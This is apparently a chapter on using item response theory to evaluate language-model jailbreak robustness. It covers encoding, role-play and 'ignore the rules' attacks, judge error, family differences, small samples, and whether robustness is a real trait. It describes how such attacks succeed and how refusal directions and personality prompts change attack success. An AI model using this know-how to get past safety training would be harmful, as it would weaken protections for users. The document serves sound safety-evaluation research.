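An evaluator can separate most of these causes with a few extra measurements. Suppose the perturbation is an encoding, and the evaluator applies it to 200 harmful requests and tests 40 language models, 20 from family A and 20 from family B. The two families are equally robust on plain requests. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the example converts average rates to logits, although a real analysis would estimate the shifts scenario by scenario.

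The judge labels 10% of responses to plain requests unsafe in both families. For encoded requests, it labels 30% unsafe in family A and 14% in family B. The encoding therefore adds 1.35 logits to the difficulty for A and 0.38 for B. The discrimination multiplier λ is 0.4, so the encoded scenarios separate robust models from weak ones less than half as sharply as the plain ones.

**Family DIF.** The two shifts differ by 0.97 logits, or 2.3 on the ETS scale. If the evaluator stopped here, B would appear to have much better safeguards against encoded requests.

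**Rescoring by hand.** This should come early, because every later step uses the labels. People label a random 400 of the 4,000 encoded responses from each family. In A's sample the judge wrongly flagged 36 safe responses and missed 4 unsafe ones. In B's it wrongly flagged 10 and missed 2. The evaluator can correct the full results with a method that the Stanford AIMS Lab recommends, called prediction-powered inference:

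corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample,

where an unsafe label counts as 1 and a safe one as 0. A's rate falls from 30% to 30 − 8 = 22%, and B's from 14% to 14 − 2 = 12%. The standard error for A is about 1.7 points if the responses are independent, and larger if they are not. A similar sample of plain responses shows no net error. The DIF is now 0.73 logits, so the judge had caused about a quarter of it.

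To test comprehension, the evaluator gives every model harmless passages in the same encoding and asks questions about them. A's models answer 90% correctly and B's 50%. If models comply only with requests they understand, A complies with 22 ÷ 90 = 24% of the requests it understands and B with 12 ÷ 50 = 24%. The DIF has disappeared, so B's advantage came from poor reading. Including comprehension in the item response model also raises λ to 0.9, so the encoded scenarios then measure robustness almost as well as the plain ones.

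More generally, Ackerman and Ma say that DIF tests can show less DIF when analysts match groups on all the relevant abilities instead of one. Matching requires the families to overlap in how well they read the encoding. If every model in A read it well and every model in B read it badly, analysts could not separate the effect of reading from any other difference between the families. Ackerman and Ma also show that DIF can arise between groups with identical abilities that approach a problem differently, so some DIF may remain even with overlap. For example, one family might write out the decoded text before it responds, while the other does not.

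The encoding still raises compliance in both families, from 10% of plain requests to 24% of the encoded requests they understand, a shift of about one logit. This increase was barely visible in B's raw figures. If the developer improved B's ability to read the encoding to A's level and changed nothing else, B's unsafe rate would rise from 12% to about 22%.

**Harmless twins.** The models answer 96% of the plain twins and 94% of the encoded ones they understand. The evaluator can combine these with the harmful requests in the simple model of refusal, where d is the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and s is strictness. Treating every safe response as a refusal gives these estimates:

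| | Refuse harmful | Answer harmless | d | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 96% | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Encoded | 76% | 94% | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Encoded, if models refused the form | 76% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the example, most of the shift is a fall in d, so encoding makes it harder for the models to recognise harm. The last row shows a hypothetical case with the same attack success rate, but where the models answer only 40% of the encoded twins. In that case, d is close to zero, and the refusals are mostly reactions to the encoding itself.

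**New requests.** Finally, the evaluator repeats the test with 100 new requests and a second encoding of the same type. The shift among understood requests is 0.9 logits, close to the original estimate. If it had been near zero, the first result would probably have come from the particular requests or from choosing the most effective encoding. Maple and colleagues guard against part of this problem by choosing attack settings on separate development requests.

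### From patterns to verdicts

The worked example contains three effects. The judge's errors are an artifact for any purpose, the difference in reading is a second trait, and the remaining shift of about one logit is added difficulty on the trait that the plain requests measure. The table lists the patterns that support each verdict.

| Verdict | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Harder item on the same trait | The shift survives rescoring, control for comprehension and new requests. Discrimination stays close to that of plain requests, and models still answer the harmless twins. |
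| Second trait: comprehension | Family DIF shrinks, or discrimination recovers, when the analysis includes scores on harmless text in the same form. |
| Second trait: reaction to form | Models refuse the harmful requests and their harmless twins at similar rates. |
| Artifact of scoring or content | The shift or DIF disappears when people rescore the responses, or the perturbed request turns out to ask for something else, as with a mistranslation. |
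| No verdict | Comprehension and family coincide, too few models understand the prompts, or the estimate changes with new requests. |

A second trait is also an artifact if the test is supposed to measure safeguards alone. The evaluator can still keep the scenarios if they fit a model with two traits and report separate scores for robustness and comprehension.

By these standards, the MLCommons results support only a few tentative verdicts. Role-play and template attacks had an average unsafe rate of 35.7%, and attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format had 32.8%. Both rates are about three times the baseline, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Any current system can presumably read most of these prompts, so comprehension probably matters little. The prompts are good candidates for harder items on the same trait, and Ai2's finding that three sets of jailbreak prompts correlated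 strongly with its safety trait supports this interpretation. The main doubt is whether the judge is accurate enough. If the true unsafe rate for role-play were still 10%, the judge would have to flag about 30% of safe responses to produce 35.7%. That error rate is high, but it is below the 37.9% that Maple and colleagues measured on their human-labelled sample.

Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules and small changes to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. These rates are only one to four points above the baseline, and judge error, selection of requests or failure to decode could have produced or hidden a difference that small, so it is unclear whether these perturbations are artifacts. The three negative gaps are also unresolved. The systems with those gaps are among the larger ones, so they more likely refused the attack's form than misread the request, but only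 harmless twins could establish that. MLCommons has kept the responses and lets authorised researchers examine them, so a team could rescore them by hand, separately for each system and attack, without running the benchmark again. Comprehension tests and harmless twins would require new responses from all eight systems.

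## Estimates from few and related models

The worked example of an encoding had 40 language models, 20 in each of two families. Real safety studies often have far fewer models per family, and many of those models are closely related. This limits how well evaluators can estimate θ, a and b, and therefore how much they can conclude about any perturbation.

### Few test-takers and many scenarios

Psychometricians built the standard fitting methods for human exams, which often have thousands of test-takers. Safety benchmarks have thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 language models for the 11,435 items of SafetyBench. Capability benchmarks can also have few models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, lists 69 models for the 198 items of GPQA Diamond and 55 for the 350 items of JudgeBench.

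Every extra scenario adds information about θ, but information about a scenario's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) comes mainly from extra language models, so the shortage of models affects the estimates of a and b more. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items to a fixed set of models improved the estimates of θ but did little for a and b. The table gives the standard error of b in the simplest case, a Rasch model with known θ and one response from each language model.

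| Language models | Scenario with 50% safe responses | Scenario with 95% safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 logits | 1.15 logits |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With one response from each of 16 models, a scenario that is safe 95% of the time will produce 0.8 unsafe responses on average. The standard error of the scenario's estimated log-odds of a safe response is about 1.15 logits, which is larger than many of the shifts that evaluators hope to detect.

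*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied these problems by simulating responses under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. It compared four fitting methods across 18,000 conditions. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that make the responses most likely, averaging over an assumed distribution of θ, usually normal. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, and variational inference replaces those draws with a faster approximation. A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses neural networks.

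Classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable methods could handle the size, but they could rank models and estimate item parameters unreliably when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Safety data may well have both problems. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for instance, the Grok configurations without reasoning were far below the average θ.

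*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* reports that the software package mirt gave no usable results with 2,000 or 5,000 items. The package can also fail when two items get nearly identical responses, as could easily happen with two versions of one request. Another package, py-irt, uses variational inference and can handle large data sets, but its estimates were substantially worse than those of the other methods.

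In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a 2PL fit to only 15 language models did not converge after two million function evaluations, even with a penalty to keep discrimination close to 1. The penalty kept every value of a at or below 1.70, but the rest of the scale stretched instead, with estimates of θ running from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. The paper cites 200 test-takers as the usual minimum for a stable 2PL. Of the safety studies, only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came close, with up to 192 models.

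Bulut (2026) reports in *Model or Scaffold?* that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well. They advise analysts to simulate data from their fitted model and check whether a second fit recovers the parameters used in the simulation. Bulut did this for coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. The simulated leaderboards had 15 models and 6 scaffolds. Estimated agent abilities correlated with the true values at 0.99, and estimated task difficulties at 0.96. But when performance depended heavily on the particular pairing of model and scaffold, estimated scaffold effects correlated with the true values at only 0.57 to 0.81. A safety evaluator might similarly be able to estimate θ reliably but not the effect of role-play on particular models.

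A good result in the simulation does not show that real responses follow the item response model, because the simulated responses were generated from it. If the first fit overestimated the discriminations, the simulated scenarios will be more informative than the real ones, and recovery will look better than it should.

### Scenarios that separate the models perfectly

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from few models. Suppose four language models are one logit below a scenario's difficulty and four are one logit above it. The four weaker models all respond unsafely and the four stronger ones all respond safely. With discrimination a, the probability of this result is σ(a)⁸, which is 8% if a = 1, 36% if a = 2, 95% if a = 5 and 99.96% if a = 10. The probability keeps rising as a increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of a is infinite.

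Chance alone can produce this pattern. If a is really 1, these eight models will separate perfectly 8% of the time. In a benchmark with 1,000 such scenarios, about 80 would appear to have unlimited discrimination, and an adaptive test would choose them first. The difficulty parameter, b, also has no finite estimate if all models respond safely or all respond unsafely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items because they had no valid answers or the same result for every model.

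A prior distribution keeps the estimates finite by giving extreme values low probability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for a and a normal prior for the item's intercept, −ab. To test the effect of these priors, they split the language models into two halves at random and fitted the 2PL to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten splits, these items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, and 68% and 76% with them.

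The loss makes a short test look more precise than it is. Near a scenario's difficulty, the standard error of θ is inversely proportional to the scenario's discrimination, a. If the selected scenarios have only 28% of their estimated discrimination, the true standard error is about 3.6 times the reported one. At 68%, it is about 1.5 times the reported one. Evaluators should therefore measure the precision of a short test on language models they did not use to choose the scenarios.

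The improvement from 28% to 68% does not show that the priors helped to identify the best items. A strong enough prior would pull every discrimination estimate in both halves toward the same value, so the selected items would keep nearly 100% of their discrimination even if the estimates contained no information. A correlation between the two halves' estimates would be a better test of whether the same items stand out. A random split also puts related models in both halves. Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 36 of the 192 models, so an item may keep its discrimination merely because Qwen models in both halves share a weakness.

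Some evaluators could avoid estimating a separate discrimination, a, for each scenario. Bulut found that the 2PL fitted data from 166 coding agents better than the Rasch model did, but the abilities estimated by the two correlated at 0.995. In Zhang and colleagues' safety data, the correlation was 0.977. The Rasch model is therefore often good enough for ranking language models. It cannot show whether a perturbation weakens discrimination, but this can be tested by adding a single multiplier λ on discrimination for all the scenarios with that perturbation. With data from only a few models, λ can be estimated much better than hundreds of separate slopes.

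### Scores near the ceiling

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists poor separation among the best models as one reason to doubt benchmark scores. Spagliardi and colleagues present IRT as a way to separate them. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people, 67 of 77 language models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The θ values of those 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of θ.

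On 1,000 scenarios, a score of 0.999 means one failure. The table shows how precisely such scores determine θ if all scenarios are equally difficult and a = 1.

| Failures in 1,000 | θ relative to difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 logits | 0.16 |
| 8 | 4.82 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

A model with 43 failures clearly differs from a model with one, but the raw counts already show that. The two models are 3.8 logits apart, and 2.1 of those logits lie between one failure and eight, the smallest number that differs significantly from one on an exact test. More than half of the apparent spread is therefore in a range where the order of two models could be due to chance. These proportions are only a guide, because the real benchmark's scenarios vary in difficulty and discrimination.

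Even the standard error of 1.00 understates the uncertainty, because it implies a symmetrical interval. With one failure in 1,000, the exact 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which is 5.4 logits wide. With no failures, θ has no finite estimate unless a prior provides one.

Judge error affects θ most at the top of the scale. One safe response wrongly labelled unsafe would lower θ by 0.7 logits for the model with one failure, but by only 0.02 for the model with 43. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 will produce about as many false failures as the safest model's recorded total.

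The 2PL can separate two models with the same number of failures because θ also depends on which scenarios they failed. But this relies on discriminations estimated from 77 models, most of which rarely failed. The problem is worse on SimpleSafety, another of the six benchmarks, which has only 100 items. A model that scores above 0.95 there has failed at most four items, and any ranking of such models depends on those few responses.

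Harder scenarios are a more effective remedy. If the safest model failed a fifth of the time on a harder set, each scenario would provide 0.16 units of information. Seven of them would give a slightly more precise estimate of the model's robustness than all 1,000 easy ones do.

### Sixteen models and 61 configurations

Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations were 16 base models at different sampling settings. The settings hardly affected θ. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in θ that lies between base models instead of between settings of one model, was 0.997. With an average of 3.8 configurations per model, the design effect is

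1 + 0.997 × (3.8 − 1) ≈ 3.8,

so the 61 configurations provide about as much independent evidence about θ as 16 models would.

This matters for Zhang and colleagues' finding that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. If the configurations were all independent, a 95% interval for that share would run from 25% to 49%. Counting each base model once gives 6 of 16 and an interval from 18% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues also refitted their equation to the 16 base models at a single setting and got almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.993. They offer this as evidence that the extra configurations did not distort the results, but it also suggests that they added little to the ranking.

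The settings did affect individual responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 across settings of the same model. More settings therefore reduce the noise in a model's results but cannot show how a different model would behave. Takayama and Shimizu use standard errors for item parameters that allow one model's responses to depend on each other but assume that different models are independent. They caution that related language models can also violate this assumption.

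The 16 base models were not independent. Six were versions of Gemini Flash, including a preview and a release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four were versions of Grok. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found two catalogue entries that appeared to serve the same weights.

Models from one developer can still differ a lot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, in a group of 134 models, every pair differed in their results on at least 284 of about 5,000 items. But some of those differences are noise, because a model does not reproduce its responses exactly when evaluators collect them again.

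Related models can also inflate a scenario's estimated discrimination. If all eight Grok configurations without reasoning respond unsafely to a scenario and the other 53 configurations respond safely, the scenario will appear to separate weak models from strong ones almost perfectly. But the eight configurations come from only two base models, which may share a gap in their training data.

### Small families and DIF tests

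Small families make DIF between developers very hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues had four base models from xAI and three from OpenAI. Suppose an evaluator collects one response from each model to a single scenario and compares the two families. Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, gives p = 0.03 if every model in one family responds safely and none in the other does. Any result short of this complete separation gives p > 0.05. If the scenario were one logit harder for one family and about half the responses were safe, complete separation would occur only 4% of the time. If the evaluator corrected for testing 315 requests, even complete separation would not be significant.

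The chance of detecting a difference in a scenario's difficulty rises slowly with family size. The table gives the approximate chance, at the 5% significance level, for a difference of one logit, which counts as large on the ETS scale.

| Models per family | About 50% safe | About 90% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 35% | 16% |
| 50 | 71% | 32% |
| 100 | 94% | 56% |

These chances assume that the two families are known to be equally robust and that the models in each are independent, so real tests will do worse. A study of this size may find no significant DIF in a scenario even when the DIF is large.

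A perturbation is much easier to test as a whole than scenario by scenario. Suppose an evaluator has ten models per family and gives each model 100 requests, each in plain and encoded form, and about half the responses are safe. If the effect of the encoding varies among models within a family with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the evaluator will detect a one-logit difference between the families' average effects well over 90% of the time. With so few models, evaluators should test whether encoding affects one family more than another and treat lists of individual scenarios as suggestions for closer reading.

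A significant result may still apply only to the models in the study. If four versions of Grok share training data, they may all fail a scenario for the same reason. The scenario is then harder for those four versions, but their failures are weak evidence that it will be harder for xAI's next model.

### Predicting a new family

To test whether their equation could predict the responses of a new model family, Zhang and colleagues left out one developer's models at a time, fitted the equation to the other four families and predicted the missing responses. As a simple alternative, they used a lookup table of the share of safe responses that the other families gave to each request in each language.

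The lookup table did better than the full equation. It gave a safe response from the missing family a higher predicted probability than an unsafe one 86.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the full equation and 80.7% for the equation without τ (AUCs of 0.863, 0.834 and 0.807). Zhang and colleagues explain that leaving out a family removes the responses needed to estimate its robustness, and that the lookup table does not use this estimate.

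That explanation seems incomplete. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the analyst gives the whole missing family one provisional value of θ, a wrong value would not change the order under the Rasch model, because every scenario's log-odds would move by the same amount. It can change the order under the 2PL, where curves cross. The prior on τ may also have contributed, because it pulls the difficulty of each translated request toward the value predicted from the request and language, while the lookup table keeps the observed rate. The gain from adding τ is consistent with this, since τ lets the equation fit individual translations more closely.

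For a model from a new developer, then, the fitted equation has not been shown to predict which prompts will succeed any better than a lookup table does. Neither method can estimate the model's robustness before it has been tested. Most configurations outside the Grok family gave unsafe responses less than 10% of the time, while the worst Grok configuration did so 28.1% of the time. A lookup table based on the other families could therefore rank the prompts correctly for Grok and still greatly underestimate its attack success rate. Evaluators need some responses from the new model to estimate θ, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how many would be enough for the equation to predict better than the lookup table.

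Bulut found that a simple rule did similarly well for coding agents. The rule predicts a run's success rate by averaging those of the same language model's other runs. It was tested on 36 held-out runs in which the language model and scaffold had each appeared in the training data but never together. The rule's average error was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the item response model.

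### Parameters that go out of date

In theory, item parameters do not depend on who took the test, apart from the choice of scale. But Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their estimates are specific to the language models they evaluated, not intrinsic to the items.

Part of the dependence comes only from the scale of the estimates. When Zhang and colleagues refitted their equation to the 16 base models, the θ values changed by 0.58 on average, but the ranking hardly changed. Anyone comparing θ values directly across the two fits would mistake these differences for changes in robustness. Evaluators can correct this by linking the scales through shared models or anchor items.

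A real change in difficulty is more serious. Developers train new models to resist known attacks, so an old jailbreak template may become easy for these models while new attacks remain hard. Suppose a benchmark has 50 plain scenarios with b = 0 and 50 scenarios that use a well-known template, with b = 2 estimated from older models. A new model has θ = 1, but its developer has trained it to resist the template, which lowers the difficulty of those 50 scenarios to −2 for this model.

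| | Plain scenarios | Known template | New attack (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual safe responses | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| Prediction from the old parameters | 95% | 73% | 73% |

The model responds safely to 84% of the benchmark. With the old difficulties, the Rasch model estimates its robustness at θ = 3, which is two logits too high. An evaluator who relied on that estimate would expect the tested model to withstand 73% of attempts with an equally hard new attack, but it withstands 27%. The response pattern suggests a problem, because the model did better on the supposedly harder scenarios. If the developer had also trained it on the plain requests, all the scenarios could have become easier by the same amount, and the responses would look exactly like those of a more robust model.

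The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* describes evaluation as a game in which the evaluator and the builder each have their own set of tasks. In adversarial testing, the builder also learns from each published attack. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests reproduce current benchmark scores and may not remain informative for future models. Short tests are especially easy to invalidate, because a developer needs to train on only 25 prompts.

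Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new scenarios and recalibrating old ones. They can put each new set of scenarios on the old scale by running the same older open-weight models on it. This works because an open-weight model, unlike a person, can retake a test years later without having learned anything in between. Hosted models are less suitable because providers can change them without changing their names.

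An evaluator with enough models from each period can also test for drift as a form of DIF, with older and newer models as the two groups. If a known template has become easier for the newer models relative to new attacks, its old difficulty no longer applies to them. The evaluator should then estimate a separate difficulty for the newer models, or stop using the template to compare them with older ones.

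## Whether a fitted trait is a real property of a model

Suppose that evaluators overcome all these difficulties. They test hundreds of unrelated language models, keep the item parameters up to date, check the labels by hand and find that an item response model with one trait fits very well. It is tempting to conclude that robustness is a real property, which some language models have more of than others. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

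1. An item response model with a single θ fits the responses.
2. Language models therefore differ in some lasting way that θ tracks.
3. The difference is a single property, and it causes the responses.
4. That property is robustness to misuse.

### What good fit leaves open

Data can fit an item response model even when no trait produced them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and heads counted as correct answers. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, although tossing heads is not a skill. Luck is easy to rule out, however, because differences due to luck do not repeat. In Zhang and colleagues' safety data, two halves of the responses gave nearly the same estimates of θ, so those language models clearly differed in some lasting way.

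A single factor in safety data could mean that robustness varies smoothly across language models, or that some have had thorough safety training and others very little. A factor model with one continuous trait implies the same averages and correlations as a model that sorts test-takers into two types. Borsboom and colleagues point out that the "Big Five" personality factors could equally be six personality types, because five traits imply the same correlations as six types. Full response patterns contain more information than correlations and can sometimes separate the two cases, but only with many language models.

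Good fit also does not establish what the trait measures. The Stanford AIMS Lab writes that no purely statistical procedure can show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and its research projects for students include the question of whether adversarial robustness is one coherent dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the names of their three factors summarize which benchmarks go together and are not necessarily validated constructs.

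### The case for a real cause

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a high correlation with other safety benchmarks does not make a test valid.

In their earlier paper they argue that anyone who uses a latent trait model is already committed to the trait's existence. Analysts say that they estimate θ and report a standard error, but an estimate can be wrong only if θ has a true value. The items can't define the trait either. If they did, scenarios 1 and 2 would measure one trait and scenarios 2 and 3 another, so it would make no sense to say that all three measure the same trait. Adaptive testing would make no sense either, because it gives language models different scenarios, which would then measure different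 traits.

Robustness could be defined as the share of safe responses a language model would give across every possible role-play scenario of a certain kind. This share has a true value, which a test of 200 scenarios can get wrong and different samples of scenarios can estimate, but it does not cause anything. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, call this the behaviour-domain view. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes another middle position, in which measuring means assigning a value to a parameter within a statistical model, not reading off a value that was already there.

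### General factors without a single cause

Psychologists have argued about this question for intelligence for more than a century. Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and in 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this to one cause, general intelligence. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the correlations did not require this explanation.

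Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses 300 of them at random. Any two tests share about 90 bonds, so their scores correlate at about 90 ÷ 300 = 0.3. With 20 such tests, the first eigenvalue would be about seven times the second, which is similar to the ratio on MultiJail. Yet each bond affects only about six of the tests. In a language model, the bonds might be small learned reactions to things like a chemical's name or a threatening tone.

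*Measuring mental capacity* concludes that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable but give very different accounts of how the brain works. Critics of Thomson argue that brain damage sometimes impairs a single ability, whereas damage to shared bonds should impair many. Researchers could try the same test on a language model by disabling parts of it and checking whether refusals fail for every kind of harm or only some.

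van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, offer a third explanation, which they call mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with cleaner water might also have more plants and more kinds of fish, and a factor analysis would then find a general factor of lake quality. But no single thing in the lake needs to correspond to that factor, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. In their model, each mental process grows towards a limit of its own and gets help from the others along the way. When growth stops, the level of process i is

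x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j,

where K_i is its own limit, M_ij is how much process j helps it, and the sum runs over all the other processes. Take ten processes whose limits are unrelated but vary equally, and set every M_ij to 0.05. Any two processes then correlate at 0.21, and the first eigenvalue is 3.6 times the second. That passes the usual rule for a single trait, though nothing in the model is a common cause.

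Marsman and colleagues prove that a network can be exactly equivalent to a Rasch model. In their network, every item directly influences every other with the same strength, w. Code a safe response as +1 and an unsafe one as −1, and let x₊ be the sum. The probability of a whole pattern of responses is then proportional to

exp(Σ μ_i x_i + w x₊²),

where μ_i is the item's own tendency towards a safe response. There is no trait in this formula. But exp(a²) is equal to the average of exp(2aθ) when θ follows a normal distribution with variance ½. Setting a² = w x₊² replaces the squared sum with a plain sum, which splits into a separate factor for each item. The result is a Rasch model in which item i has difficulty −μ_i and θ has a slightly unusual distribution. Any data that fit one description fit the other equally well.

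Taken literally, the network describes most adversarial tests poorly. The symptoms of depression may well influence each other, since sleeplessness can cause low mood. But evaluators usually send each scenario in a fresh conversation, so the response to one scenario cannot affect the next. The links would have to form during training, for example if learning to refuse fraud requests also changed how a model treats requests for malware.

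The explanations differ in what they predict when a developer changes a model:

| Explanation of θ | Expected result of strengthening one part |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Strengthening the cause improves all scenarios in line with their discrimination. A change limited to one kind of harm does not spread. |
| Thomson's bonds | Strengthening one bond improves the scenarios that use it and no others. |
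| Mutualism | Further training on one kind of harm also improves the kinds linked to it. |

Correlations can sometimes help too. van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, propose a statistical test that compares a single common cause with a sparse network, in which most items have no direct link. In a sparse network, many pairs of items are uncorrelated once the analyst holds the other items fixed, whereas a common cause always leaves some correlation. That remaining correlation shrinks as the number of items grows. If every pair of items correlates at 0.5 because of a common cause, it is 0.1 with ten items and 0.001 with a thousand. A few hundred language models are far too few to distinguish 0.001 from zero, so experiments on the models themselves look more promising.

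### An index instead of a cause

Borsboom and colleagues contrast traits that cause responses with indices that summarise them. Their example of an index is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's socioeconomic status, but the status does not cause the pay rise. If θ is an index, a language model counts as robust because it responds safely, so its robustness does not explain its responses.

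A pragmatist can reply to the realist that an index can be useful even if it does not measure a real property. Socioeconomic status may help predict health, and a company choosing between two language models mainly wants to know which will do less harm. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, similarly propose to measure stable regularities in the behaviour of AI systems without claiming anything about inner experience.

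Borsboom and colleagues object that someone who wants only a summary has no reason to take its weights from a theory of latent traits. For example, suppose that one scenario tests whether a language model will help to make a pathogen, and that its results are unrelated to those on every other scenario. A two-parameter model will give the scenario a discrimination near zero, so it will barely affect the score. An evaluator building an index might give it the largest weight because the harm would be so great. Adaptive testing is also harder to defend for an index, since replacing one scenario with another changes what the index summarizes.

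Evaluators who choose the pragmatic view should therefore justify their weights with evidence from outside the test, such as how often attackers use each perturbation or how well the score predicts harmful responses in real use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that consequential safety claims need predictive evidence of this kind and that safety evaluation has "barely scratched the surface".

### Changing a single language model

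A trait can explain differences between people without acting as a cause within any one of them. Borsboom and colleagues give the example that we can say Einstein scored higher than John on an IQ test because he was more intelligent, but this comparison does not show that intelligence acted as a force within Einstein. Height, by contrast, has an effect we can see in one person, since Einstein can reach a higher shelf if we give him platform shoes. The philosopher Weinberger objected that any cause must act within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom says the objection made clear how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

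Language models are easier to experiment on than people. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, notes that researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and check whether its scores change as the theory predicts. It warns that it is still difficult to prove that a latent trait causes the scores.

In the best-known experiment of this type, from 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity. When they removed that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. These results made a single cause look plausible. In 2025, however, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported that several independent directions can control refusal in the same model, which fits Thomson's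 picture of many causes better.

Neither result is direct evidence about θ, because θ describes differences between many language models and a direction exists inside one. Two models can also refuse by similar mechanisms and still differ greatly in robustness.

### Stability under ordinary instructions

If robustness is a lasting property of a language model, it should not change much with irrelevant circumstances. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven open-weight models with three published attacks. They prepared attack prompts for 50 harmful requests against each model in its default state. Then they sent the same prompts again after adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Each system prompt gave the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or agreeable,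 and was unrelated to safety.

At least one personality raised the attack success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. We would expect about 17 or 18 if the default were one of six interchangeable states. The size of the changes is more striking. The largest rise was for Llama-2-7B under one attack, where the conscientious personality raised the rate from 2% to 58%, a shift of 4.2 logits. The same personality raised the rate by four points under a second attack and did not raise it under the third. For Llama-3.1-8B, one attack's success rate fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

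Yet the ranking of the models barely changed. The paper gives the rates for all seven models in every state for the attack that produced the 56-point rise, and the rank correlation between the default order and the order under each personality is between 0.92 and 0.96. The default rates ranged from 2% to 98%, and a ranking of models that far apart is unlikely to change much. The two most robust models, both versions of Llama 2, swapped places under three of the five personalities. So θ looks stable enough to separate very different models but not similar ones. All seven models are old and small by current standards.

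For one model and one attack, Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt. The five personalities stayed in the same order, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that a prompt's meaning matters as well as its wording. But the average success rate across personalities was 31% with the paraphrases and 20% with the original prompts, so the wording also had a considerable effect.

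They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of this model, Llama-2-13B, just before each response, and found a direction in that activity that separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly. Personalities that moved the model further along this direction had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. That figure comes from only six states, and they had trained the classifier on attacks in those same states. With 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as a philosophy tutor and a performance engineer, the correlation dropped to 0.61. Park and colleagues do not claim that the direction causes the outcomes.

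Evaluators can handle the instability by estimating a separate θ for each combination of language model and system prompt. Each θ then describes a deployed product, so the developer of the underlying model cannot quote it as a property of the model alone.

### Robustness and general capability

The fitted robustness trait could also be general capability. Ai2's analysis separated safety from reasoning, but the result depends on its choice of benchmarks. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests checking this experimentally by giving a model different personalities and seeing whether its safety score changes while its capability test score stays the same. If so, the safety score reflects more than capability. It might still not reflect robustness, since a personality that changes the tone of the responses could mislead the judge.

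Correlations between safety and capability scores need care, because measurement error makes two traits look more distinct than they are. If the scores correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the traits themselves correlate at

0.72 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.9.

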